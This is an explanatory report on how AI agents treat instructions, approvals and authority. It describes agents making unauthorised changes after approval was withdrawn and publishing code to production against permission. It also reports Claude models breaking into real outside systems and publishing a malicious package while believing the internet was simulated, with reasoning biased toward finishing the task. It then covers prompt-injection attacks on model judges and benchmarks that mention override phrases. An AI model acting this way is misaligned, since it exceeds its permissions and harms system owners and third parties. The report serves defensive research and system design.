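In the main experiment, five models carried out 18 tasks that involved changing records on small services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. When nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the task with an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, these counts fell to 1 and 0. The smaller Gemma 4 31B went from 34 to 10, so notices are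 not always enough.

In 22 of the 36 runs without a notice, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have found the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. A separate tool for checking an approval's status helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 used it after the change in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes.

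Checks in the service stopped every unauthorised change, but only because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In a coding experiment, the owner withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 tried to publish in all 12 runs, and the service refused. In 11 of these runs, they then published to a separately approved staging area, as their instructions directed. Without the check, the agents published the code to production in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests, so judging the agents by those tests alone would have counted these runs as successes.

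Commit-time authorisation checks only the conditions that somebody has recorded. If nobody records that the rollback depends on version 4.1, the service will accept Monday's approval. An agent that can reach production another way, such as through an unrestricted shell, avoids the check. Overly strict conditions block useful work. When approvals depended on the exact version of a ticket, the first of two approved edits changed the version, which invalidated the approval for the second. The main experiment used synthetic tasks, and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

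### When an agent takes the real world for a test

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

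Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some exercises, and the company found a fourth incident in August. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other case as serious. Such incidents seem to be rare in Anthropic's records, although the first search shows that a review by AI can miss them.

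The models responded differently to signs that they were acting on real systems. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package repository. When it ran into the site's bot protection, it suspected that the site was real and reasoned that uploading the package would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and continued. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic later showed the evidence to other copies of the model one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1% of it as real.

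An internal research model ran tests and concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. It broke into another organisation's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It then attacked an outside machine that it believed belonged to the exercise.

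In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. So a model writing "this is a simulation" in its reasoning is weak evidence that it acted out of an honest misunderstanding.

As in the rollback example, the agents relied on a condition that did not hold. They could have compared "no internet access" with what they were able to reach. But checking whether a system is real isn't enough. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's decision with a registration record showing that the company was real, the model still acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

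None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. A list of permitted systems would have applied whether the internet was real or simulated, but the models might have stopped taking it into account. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is a good reason for harnesses to repeat important limits, even though repeated reminders are one reason agents keep acting on old instructions.

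### Should tests carry a label?

Open labels could prevent both kinds of mistake. Senders have little reason not to label a message that tests software, such as the one in the queue example, because they aren't trying to measure how the receiving agent behaves. The harness can then read the label and keep the message away from working agents. If the message's content is harmless, the test does no damage even if the label gets lost.

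Labels are harder to justify in a test of the agent itself, because an agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic expects this to make testing more difficult as models improve. An agent may also behave worse if it thinks nothing real is at stake. When Anthropic recreated the exercises in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to tell how they would have behaved on a real system.

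The effect of labels probably depends on the task. Cerruti and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated, and in some cases that the evaluation was about authorisation. They found only small and inconsistent effects on how the models handled permissions.

Evaluators can reasonably leave tests of an agent's conduct unlabelled, but they should not rely on a claim about internet access to keep the agent contained. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Evaluators can also specify which systems the agent may use and give it a working way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's session with permission to end the task if the environment failed, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

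An agent should treat a test label as a reason to hold back, never as permission to do something it otherwise couldn't. If an agent ignores a real deletion order that was wrongly marked as a test, the owner can usually send the order again, but if it attacks a real server that it was told was simulated, the damage may be permanent. Alarms are an exception because ignoring a real one can do just as much harm, so an agent that receives an alarm marked as a test should check with whoever runs the alarm system that it really is one.

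## How can a system establish who sent an instruction and what it permits?

A system can show the model where a message came from and let the model decide how to respond. Alternatively, ordinary software outside the model can check the message or the action that follows from it. Developers can do both, but experiments from 2026 suggest they should not rely on the model alone when an action could do serious harm.

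### Marking text as untrusted

OpenAI's rules give tool output no authority, so a developer might try to protect a model by presenting untrusted text as tool output. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They used models to judge other models' answers. In one task, the judge read a school maths problem, the correct answer and a candidate's answer, and decided whether the candidate was right.

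Developers usually paste the candidate's answer into the user's message. Gros and Gleave instead added a made-up tool call to the judge's conversation and put the answer in its result. The call's only purpose was to put the text under the least trusted marker.

They tested seven models on this task and two others: scoring an answer from 1 to 10 and choosing the better of two. Three attacker models searched for a single piece of text that would win a good verdict on any question without answering it. Each search lasted seven rounds, and the researchers then tried the best text on 60 new questions.

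Attacks succeeded more often with the mock call than without it in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. On the maths task, the share of attacks that fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 57% to 91% with the mock call. When GPT-5.4 was warned not to trust the candidate's text, 2% of attacks succeeded if that text was in the user's message. With the mock call, 63% succeeded, even though the tool's description repeated the warning.

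Many of the successful texts included claims that the answer had already been checked, such as "auto-validated". Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to treat tool results as true because search results and program output are usually accurate. If so, marking text as a tool result may make a model less likely to follow instructions in it but more likely to believe its claims. A model might also believe an honest subagent that wrongly reports "all checks passed", though the study included no honest mistakes.

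The judges gave a single verdict rather than working as agents, and most reasoned little beforehand. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with moderate reasoning, the success rate with the mock call fell from 97% to 27%, and the mock call did less harm. Attacks tuned to a reasoning model might do better.

Gros and Gleave point out that a role marker has to indicate both where a text came from and how far to trust it. They suggest separating tool results whose instructions the model should carry out, such as a to-do file the user named, from results it should only read. Current markers cannot make this distinction.

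### Who carries, who approves and who pays

In Zhu and colleagues' example of an unapproved $100 expense claim, an agent that can request payments receives the message "the expense is approved". Suppose the company requires approval from any two of a manager, an accountant and an auditor. Software could check for two of those approvals instead of relying on the message.

Zhu and colleagues describe such a system with three structures. The communication graph records which agents can send messages to which others. An assistant may be able to forward the approval to the payment agent, but this gives it no right to approve anything. The authorisation structure lists, for each protected action $x$, the groups whose joint signatures are enough. For the $100 payment, these are

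$$\mathcal{Q}_x = \{\{\text{manager, accountant}\}, \{\text{manager, auditor}\}, \{\text{accountant, auditor}\}\}.$$

The execution graph records who can request the payment and whether the payment tool checks for a valid approval before it pays. This check is a tool gate, and the model has no part in it.

The approval reaches the tool as a proof $\pi$, a bundle of signed statements. The tool accepts it if

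$$\text{Verify}_x(\pi) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Bind}_x(\pi) \wedge \text{Fresh}(\pi) \wedge \exists Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x : Q \subseteq S(\pi)\big]$$

equals 1. $\text{Bind}$ requires the signatures to cover this claim, this expense and this action, so an approval for a taxi can't pay for a dinner. $\text{Fresh}$ requires the proof to be within its time limit. $S(\pi)$ is the set of different people who signed, so two signatures from the manager count once. The last condition requires the signers to include one of the permitted groups.

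The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to control to get a valid proof for a false claim:

$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|.$$

One signer can authorize an action if a single signature is enough, while a two-of-three rule requires two signers. This holds only if each signer controls a separate key. If one agent holds both the manager's and the accountant's keys, it can supply both of the signatures the policy requires.

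The authority cut also assumes that honest signers never approve a false claim without support. This is its weakest assumption when the error is accidental. If the manager and the accountant rely on the same mistaken spreadsheet, both may sign in good faith. Requiring two signatures therefore protects better against one careless signer than against an error the signers share.

### How routes and labels affect a model's choice

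Zhu and colleagues tested parts of this framework separately, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every experiment included all four models. A model received a claim and could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had a true and a false version that looked identical to the model.

The route a message took made no large difference when its final wording stayed the same. Across 120 tasks and all four models, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a clear change of ten percentage points or more, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The models could not see the route, so this mainly checked that the set-up had no hidden effect. It doesn't show how a model would react to being told that a message had passed through five agents.

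In another experiment, the agents along the route could rewrite the message. The researchers reported detailed results for one approval policy, comparing two routes on 30 tasks. GPT-5.4's false claims led to the protected action 33 percentage points less often on the first route than on the second, and Claude's did so 17 points less often. Llama's rate was 7 points higher on the first route, and Nemotron's was the same on both. A repeat on the same tasks gave a similar pattern. Valid proofs survived at least 97.5% of the time on the first route, so lost proofs probably don't explain the difference. But the routes differed in several ways, so it is unclear which kind of rewriting mattered. A harness can avoid some of this uncertainty by delivering the original message alongside any summary of it.

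Zhu and colleagues then varied the label on the claim, using 60 tasks and three models. The table gives the percentage of false claims on which each model requested the protected action.

| What accompanied the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Words asserting authority | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| A verified identity | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
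| A source that was out of date or out of scope | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Details irrelevant to authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

None of these labels gave permission for the action, so Claude was right not to request it. But because Claude never requested it, the experiment can't show whether the labels affected its behavior. Llama requested the action so often with no signature at all that a label could hardly have raised the rate, though it did respond to signs that the source was out of date or out of scope.

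Nemotron's results are harder to interpret. A verified identity stopped it from acting on false claims but also on true ones, where the rate fell from 56.7% to zero. The label did not help it tell the two apart. Irrelevant details raised its rate to 83.3%, so it may have been reacting to the format of the extra text rather than the verified identity.

Labels had a clearer effect when they granted authority. In the experiment described earlier, authenticated delegation made Claude much more likely to act on both true and false claims. Nemotron's rate of acting on false claims rose by a similar amount, between 33.3 and 37.5 points. Only these two models passed the experiment's validity checks. In every condition, the rates for true and false claims differed by at most 4.2 points.

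A model can reasonably act more readily when somebody has delegated authority. The danger is that it has to rely on the text's claim of delegation, because it can't check a cryptographic signature by reading about one. When Zhu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of defect into the proofs, only one, the reuse of an old proof, substantially reduced requests in at least three of the four models. A model can notice that defect from the dates, but software has to catch those that don't show in the text.

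### A gate at the tool

Zhu and colleagues compared what models requested with what the tool carried out. They ran 48 tasks with all four models, including 240 cases per model in which the claim was false and the proof invalid. The tool never carried out the protected action in these cases, although Nemotron requested it in 52.1% of them, Llama in 54.2% and GPT-5.4 in 0.8%. Claude never requested it.

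That zero follows from the design, because the tool acts only on a valid proof and every route to the action went through the tool. The experiment also shows how much depended on the gate, which stopped more than half of the cases with Llama and had nothing to stop with Claude. A test that counted only completed actions would have made the two models look equally safe.

In all 257 cases where the tool refused, the model then chose a safe step. But by then the harness had also shown it the correct record, so this isn't evidence that a bare refusal would work as well.

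A gate can't stop a false claim if the required signers have vouched for it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by letting some of the simulated signers vouch for false claims. With one such signer, Claude requested the action in 40% of cases under a single-signature rule, and in none when the policy required two particular signatures. With two such signers, Claude requested it in 33.3% of cases under the two-signature policy. Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of cases even when every signer was honest and no valid proof could exist. The authority cut therefore limits which false proofs can exist but doesn't predict what a model will request.

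In a further experiment, the tool acted on no false claims when the number of dishonest signers was below the authority cut, and on all of them when it reached the cut. This result comes from Llama alone. Claude and Nemotron formatted their answers correctly in the pilot but failed behavioural tests, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge may have excluded cautious models. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works as designed but provides little evidence about models in general.

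They also attempted an experiment on the whole chain, from messages through approvals to actions, but excluded it after finding that the agents forwarding messages had produced malformed ones that the original checks missed. The individual experiments, which all used synthetic tasks, don't show how the three structures work together.

### The confused deputy

Agent B's deletion in the queue example resembles an old problem in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

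A user who could not write to the billing file could still name it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would overwrite it. *Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that the operating system allowed this because it checked whether the compiler could write to the file, and it could. The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and it used the administrator's authority to do what the user had asked.

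A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them. Agent B acted as one when it relied on what A told it and used its own permission to delete the records.

This can happen even when nobody has planted any text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't permitted to access the personnel database, but the agent is. If the agent answers, it has used its own access when it should have used the employee's.

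Limiting an agent to its user's permissions would solve the salary case but not the queue accident, because B worked for the database's owner, who was allowed to delete anything. Permissions can also become too broad as work passes between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes this to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The payment service pays because the subagent's credential is valid and the service has no way to check whether the user asked for a payment.

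The text in that example comes from an attacker, but genuine invoices also contain requests for payment. The orchestrator could make the same mistake with one that the user wanted to dispute.

Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. A user would then give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, and could open only files they were allowed to write. In the queue example, A would have had to give B a capability to delete the records. A had none, so its message would not have given B permission to delete them.

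### Why access to a tool is not permission to use it

Common agent software mostly checks which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. (The "capability gates" of the title are lists of available tools, not Hardy's capabilities.) All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular amount or account number, is allowed.

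The packages do check the form of a call, for instance that an amount is a number. But a well-formed account number may still belong to the wrong person. Developers can add a stricter check, so the finding applies only to the default settings.

Mellafe Zuvic built such a check, called ScopeGate. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code checks whether the tool is on the operator's list, whether restricted values such as account numbers are on their own lists, and whether any amount is within a set limit. Some actions also need a key that identifies the request, which helps catch duplicates. The gate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The lists must come from the operator, because a model that could extend them could approve its own calls.

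In a demonstration, LangChain's default settings allowed a call to change a merchant's payout account to an unknown one, but ScopeGate refused it. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls by a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals and adapt. The prepared attempts exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted amounts that were not numbers.

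ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but that is too few to show that it would rarely get in the way. It also checks values and not the reason for a call. If the operator's list permits B to delete records older than 30 days, A's test message produces a call that passes every check. To stop that deletion, the gate would need to ask for the owner's approval of this particular deletion, as the payment tool does in Zhu and colleagues' example. (It would also have to check that the approval still holds at the moment of action.)

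Checking each tool call is useful even when no message misleads the agent. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that had tools for reading private data. All of them retrieved significantly more than the user's request called for, and they retrieved more when the request was less specific. The researchers then had the model justify each call by reference to the request and removed the calls it couldn't justify. Most of the improvement came from removing calls rather than from writing the justifications.

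### A refund request with its evidence attached

A gate needs evidence to check. One requirement for multi-agent systems in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is that software can trace each agent's authority back through every hand-over to a grant from a human. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that does this for messages and also lets the receiver check some of the facts a sender reports.

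In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order and that the refund tests passed. Signing the message with A's own key wouldn't help B much, because an agent that is wrong about the tests can sign its mistake. The protocol therefore takes the record-keeping and the keys away from A:

1. A asks for permission on exact terms: refunds on order 81 only, up to $200, for one hour, with no right to pass the permission on. A separate service, the signer, puts the request to Alice, whom the company has named as an approver. It records the request and her answer.
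2. When Alice approves, the signer issues a grant with those terms.
3. A runs the tests through an executor, another service that A doesn't control. The executor reports the result, and the signer records that this exact command ran and succeeded.
4. A writes its message to B and attaches the grant and the relevant records. The signer confirms that the message comes from A's session, adds the time and a single-use number, and signs it.
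5. B's software checks the signature, confirms that the message is meant for B and has not arrived before, and compares the request with the grant. It then checks whether the records support each of A's claims.

The signer keeps its records in a log that allows additions but no changes, and A can't write to it. The log combines short fingerprints of the records in a tree, so B can confirm that a record is in the log without seeing the other records or contacting the signer.

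B's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If A had run the tests itself, the log would contain only A's own report, and the claim would stay unproven however confidently A stated it. Marking it unproven would help with honest mistakes, since an agent can misread a failed test as a success. The software then accepts the message, accepts it with a warning that a claim is unproven, or rejects it. It rejects a request for $500 on order 81 because the amount exceeds Alice's grant.

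An approval has to match the request it supports, which is hard to check because agents name their own tool calls. An agent could ask for approval to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and later cite Alice's approval of it to support a refund. The protocol therefore links her answer to a record of what she was asked. In an early version, a receiver that relied on the overall verdict could also accept her approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request.

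To evaluate the protocol, Ghosh built 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained something false, such as an invented event, a failed test reported as a success or an expired grant. The protocol rejected 626 of the false messages, accepted 76 with a warning and accepted 10 without one. The plain form of Google's agent-to-agent protocol, A2A, accepted all 712 because it doesn't check such claims. Ghosh's simulations of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Even three of them combined accepted 365, mostly because they don't link a claim to a record made by someone other than the sender.

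All 10 errors involved outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since changed. The records were genuine, but they showed only what was true when they were made. A receiver can reduce the problem by rejecting old evidence.

Ghosh had set four targets in advance. The protocol missed two of them, which were to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims, or 97.4%. The other two correctly said that an agent had reached a website, but the site had answered "not found", which the log recorded as a failure. The protocol met the remaining two targets. It left unproven all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report, and two separately written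 verifiers agreed on every message.

These figures probably overstate how well the protocol works. Ghosh designed the protocol, the false messages and the simulations of its rivals. In a first round of tests, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and Ghosh fixed several flaws this round revealed before running the final one. The results show that the protocol handles the kinds of falsehood it was built for, but an independent set of messages would be a harder test.

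Ghosh suggests running the verifier before the model sees a message, dropping rejected messages and marking each remaining claim as either proven or only the sender's word. Dropping messages is more dependable than marking claims. Louck and colleagues found that a model can correctly repeat who made a claim and still rely on it, so marking a claim as unproven may not stop B from acting on it. If the refund must depend on passing tests, the software that issues it should require the proof.

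### What signatures and gates miss

A valid signature shows who signed and what they signed. If Alice approves a refund after misreading the order, the refund still passes every check in the protocol. The records have similar limits. A recorded test run shows that a command finished without an error, but the command may have skipped the tests that matter. An accurate record of the last step may not show what went wrong before it, as with the email agent's invented email.

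A signature also cannot show whether the sender meant the request seriously. Suppose the queue in the example used Ghosh's protocol and B accepted deletion requests only with a grant from the owner. If A had no grant, B's software would reject the test message, and the records would be safe. But if A were the agent that normally schedules deletions, it would have a valid grant to request the deletion of old records, and a realistic test message would carry the same signature and grant as a real one.

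The message needs to be openly labeled as a test in a way that software can act on, such as a separate request type that the deletion tool doesn't accept. Whoever builds the queue has to provide this label. Better cryptography won't fix the problem, because nothing about the message is forged.

Advice in ordinary prose is the hardest for a gate to check. A gate examines actions, so the subagent's line "Delete the recordings folder" reaches the model unchecked as part of a report. If the model then deletes the folder, the gate lets it through because the operator allows the coding agent to delete files inside its own project. A stricter gate could require the user's approval for every deletion, but this would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

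Some advice never leads to an action that a gate could examine. If a sibling agent writes that a backup has already run, the receiving agent may skip its own. When Claude told itself "That's enough, thanks!" and abandoned a search for flights, it made no forbidden call. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate also doesn't check text meant for people. An agent that can't delete a module can still assure its user that nobody needs the module, and the user may then delete it.

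Zhu and colleagues suggest combining verified senders, approvals for specific actions and independent checks of the facts, but they have not tested the combination. For the queue, this would mean confirming that A sent the message, that the owner approved this deletion, and that the retention period had expired. A message might still pass all three checks by mistake, but only if several things went wrong at once.

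### How much do the checks slow agents down?

Developers may object that checking every action would make agents too slow or too expensive. The measured delay and expense vary widely, mainly because some systems use a language model to judge each action and others use fixed rules.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts a coding agent's calls to the operating system and has a model judge the critical ones. On software repair tasks with no attack, it made about eight judgments per task, which added 79% to the time and 38% to the cost. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, made about 64 model calls per task and took more than four times as long as an agent with no checks. A rule-based system in the same comparison added very little time.

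Systems that use a model only for unusual cases fall in between on speed. In *ToolFence* (2026), ordinary code approves calls that match a plan for the task, and a model reviews the rest. The average task took 10.3 seconds instead of 6.3. With CaMeL, a stricter design in which the model writes restricted code for each task, the average was 81.7 seconds. In *TraceGrant* (2026), tasks took 32% longer on one benchmark and 41% longer on another.

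Once someone has written the rules, checking a message against them takes little time. Ghosh's verifier takes about a millisecond per message, and the sender waits about a second for the log to produce usable evidence. Both delays are short compared with the time a model takes to write the message. A message with one claim grows to between 4 and 6 kilobytes.

Fixed rules can also be as accurate as a model when the policy is clear. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compared the two on 20 scenarios, and both made every decision correctly, though the model used about 2,700 tokens of input each time. But the researchers wrote the scenarios together with the rules, so the test is weak evidence about cases nobody anticipated, which are the best reason to use a model.

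These figures leave out the time people spend writing rules and answering requests for approval. Waiting for Alice could easily take longer than all the other steps in the refund. An operator can reduce the waiting by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and by approving a class of actions in advance, as Alice did when she allowed refunds of up to $200.

Refusals have drawbacks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) notes that when its gate rejects a call, the agent has to plan again, which uses more of the model's time. Strict approval rules can also leave justified work undone. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a two-of-three rule protected against a single bad signer, but under it Claude requested the protected payment on only 0.8% of true claims.

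## How is agents' handling of unintended instructions tested?

Before installing a new agent, the owner of the database in the queue example might want to know whether a stray message could make the agent delete records. The owner could post "delete all records older than 30 days" from another agent's account and watch what happens. If the new agent does nothing, the owner can't tell whether it recognised that the sender had no right to order deletions or would refuse to delete records for anyone.

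A fair test shows the agent the same sentence in pairs of situations that differ in one respect. In one pair, the sentence comes from another agent in one case and from the owner in the other. In a second pair, the owner sends both copies, but one is marked in the context as part of a drill. In a third, one copy is from this morning and the other is from last month and has already been carried out. Everything else stays the same, including the length of the context and the agent's tools. The agent also needs some way to discover the difference, such as a label, a written policy or a record it can look up, because otherwise even a perfect agent could only guess.

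The test sentence should also read as it would in ordinary work. An agent that has learned to spot obvious phrases such as "Ignore your previous instructions" can pass the test without considering who has the authority to instruct it.

When an agent works through web pages and mailboxes, it takes some care to keep everything identical except the detail being tested. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark of everyday hazards such as allergies and medication interactions, renders every page from the same specification, so that conditions can differ only in where a single sentence appears. It tests whether agents notice a hazard rather than whose instructions they follow, but the same technique would suit tests of how agents handle messages.

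### Two rates and the harm behind them

A fair test measures two rates. The wrongful compliance rate is the share of messages without authority, including drills and expired orders, that an agent acts on. The rightful compliance rate is the share of properly authorised messages that it acts on. Both are needed because an agent can get a wrongful rate of zero by doing nothing, or a rightful rate of 100% by obeying every message.

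Suppose the owner tries two candidates, A and B (new agents, not the two on the queue), on 100 messages of each kind. A acts on 30 of the unauthorised messages and 95 of the authorised ones. B acts on 5 and 60. B looks safer, but in use most messages are probably genuine. If 1% of 10,000 messages lack authority, the two agents make these errors:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages obeyed, out of 100 | 30 | 5 |
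| Authorised messages missed, out of 9,900 | 495 | 3,960 |

B avoids 25 wrongful actions and leaves 3,465 more proper orders undone. The choice depends on how much harm each error does. Let $c_w$ be the cost of obeying a message that lacks authority, $c_m$ the cost of missing one that has it, and $p$ the share of messages that lack authority. B is the better choice if

$$\frac{c_w}{c_m} > \frac{0.35\,(1-p)}{0.25\,p},$$

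where 0.35 and 0.25 are the differences between the agents' rightful and wrongful rates. With $p$ at 1%, the right-hand side is about 139, so a wrongful action has to be 139 times as bad as a missed order before B is worth having. An agent that books meeting rooms will rarely reach that ratio. One that can permanently delete customer records easily might, if a missed order only means that somebody sends it again. The owner could also install A and put a tool gate on deletions alone.

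The threshold moves a lot with $p$. If 10% of messages lacked authority, it would be about 13.

A test should count questions separately from refusals. If B asked for confirmation in most of the 3,960 cases, each miss might take a minute of the owner's time, and the comparison would look quite different. A test also needs enough trials. If an agent obeys none of 100 unauthorised messages, its true rate of obeying them could still be about 3%, which is too high for an action nobody can undo.

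### Tests of conflicting instructions

Many benchmarks give a model contradictory instructions and check which one it follows. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called ManyIH-Bench, which deliberately avoids the wording attackers use. Its 853 tasks attach a priority number to each competing instruction. Half are small programming problems with 12 style instructions. For example, one instruction may ask for tabs and another for four spaces, and the model should follow whichever takes priority. The other half add conflicts to longer prompts from 46 real agents.

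ManyIH-Bench assigns priorities at random, so an agent can be required to follow a sentence in one task and disregard the same sentence in another. In this respect, the benchmark is close to the paired design.

The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%. An answer passes only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and a program must also work. A model that gets five of six style rules right therefore scores zero, so the failure rate doesn't show how often models followed the wrong instruction. Another experiment isolates the effect of conflict better by keeping the number of winning instructions fixed. Going from 6 priority levels with no conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts reduced accuracy by between 7 and 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

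Models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. In a version where higher numbers take priority, the researchers changed each number by at most three without changing their order. For five of six models, at least 8% of the tasks then switched between pass and fail, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks from 15.5% with none to 60.9% with the most.

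ManyIH-Bench still differs considerably from the queue accident. In the benchmark, every competing instruction is addressed to the model and comes with a stated rank, whereas the agent on the queue read a line that was not meant for it and had no ranks to compare.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study from the security company HiddenLayer, tested how models handle conflicting instructions from users and stray instructions in tool output. It ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios. In some, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In others, a user sets an ordinary task and the model finds a stray instruction in a tool's output, such as a project's README, a product description or a support ticket. On average, models kept to the system message in 84.6% of the user conflicts and resisted the stray instruction in 69.6% of the tool-output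 cases.

Some of the tool-output instructions in IH-Benchmark ask the agent to do something extra, such as buy an item or close other people's tickets, without contradicting the user's task. This makes the benchmark a better guide to accidents than a test in which every instruction conflicts with the task. Models resisted 77.7% of the time in the category that tests whether the agent may take an action at all, which includes purchases and closing tickets. This average probably overstates how often an agent would resist without a warning, because two thirds of the tool-output scenarios told the model not to trust tool output.

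The researchers delivered each instruction in four ways. The simplest was to add it to the tool's normal output. The most elaborate made the output appear to have ended, acknowledged the genuine content, and asked the model to pause its task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models resisted the instruction.

| Model | Plain instruction | Most elaborate delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
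| GPT-5.4 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.8 | 86.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 50.6 | 77.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 46.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Average of 32 configurations | 75.4 | 64.0 |

The plain version most resembles an accidental instruction, and models still followed it about a quarter of the time. Grok 4.20 did worse on plain instructions than on elaborate ones, possibly because the elaborate wording made the attack easier to recognise. If so, a test that used only attackers' tricks would have overrated it. The average of 75.4% also hides very large differences between models, so it is almost no help in choosing between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3 235B.

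Resistance also depended on what the instruction asked for. Models resisted instructions to close other tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to change the form of the answer, such as its language, only about half the time. A test that plants harmless instructions may therefore overstate how readily an agent would do something destructive.

McCauley and colleagues also checked whether models had resisted the instructions by abandoning the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 passing answers, a judge rated 79% as completing the task and another 17% as substantially completing it. But the tool output in these scenarios never contains an instruction that the model should follow. A model that ignored every instruction in tool output would therefore pass all of them, yet fail many of Mavali and colleagues' terminal tasks. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that a system can delegate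 authority to a tool, such as an authenticated permission checker, and treat that as a separate setting.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built ManyIH-Bench, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists scores above 99% on two-level hierarchy tests, such as attempts to extract the system prompt. They contrast this with GPT-5.4's 39.5% on ManyIH-Bench. The gap is hard to interpret because the models are different and the tests have little in common. A high extraction score shows that a model protects a text when its developer has told it to, but in the queue example, Agent B may have had no instructions about who could order deletions.

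### Changing only the source

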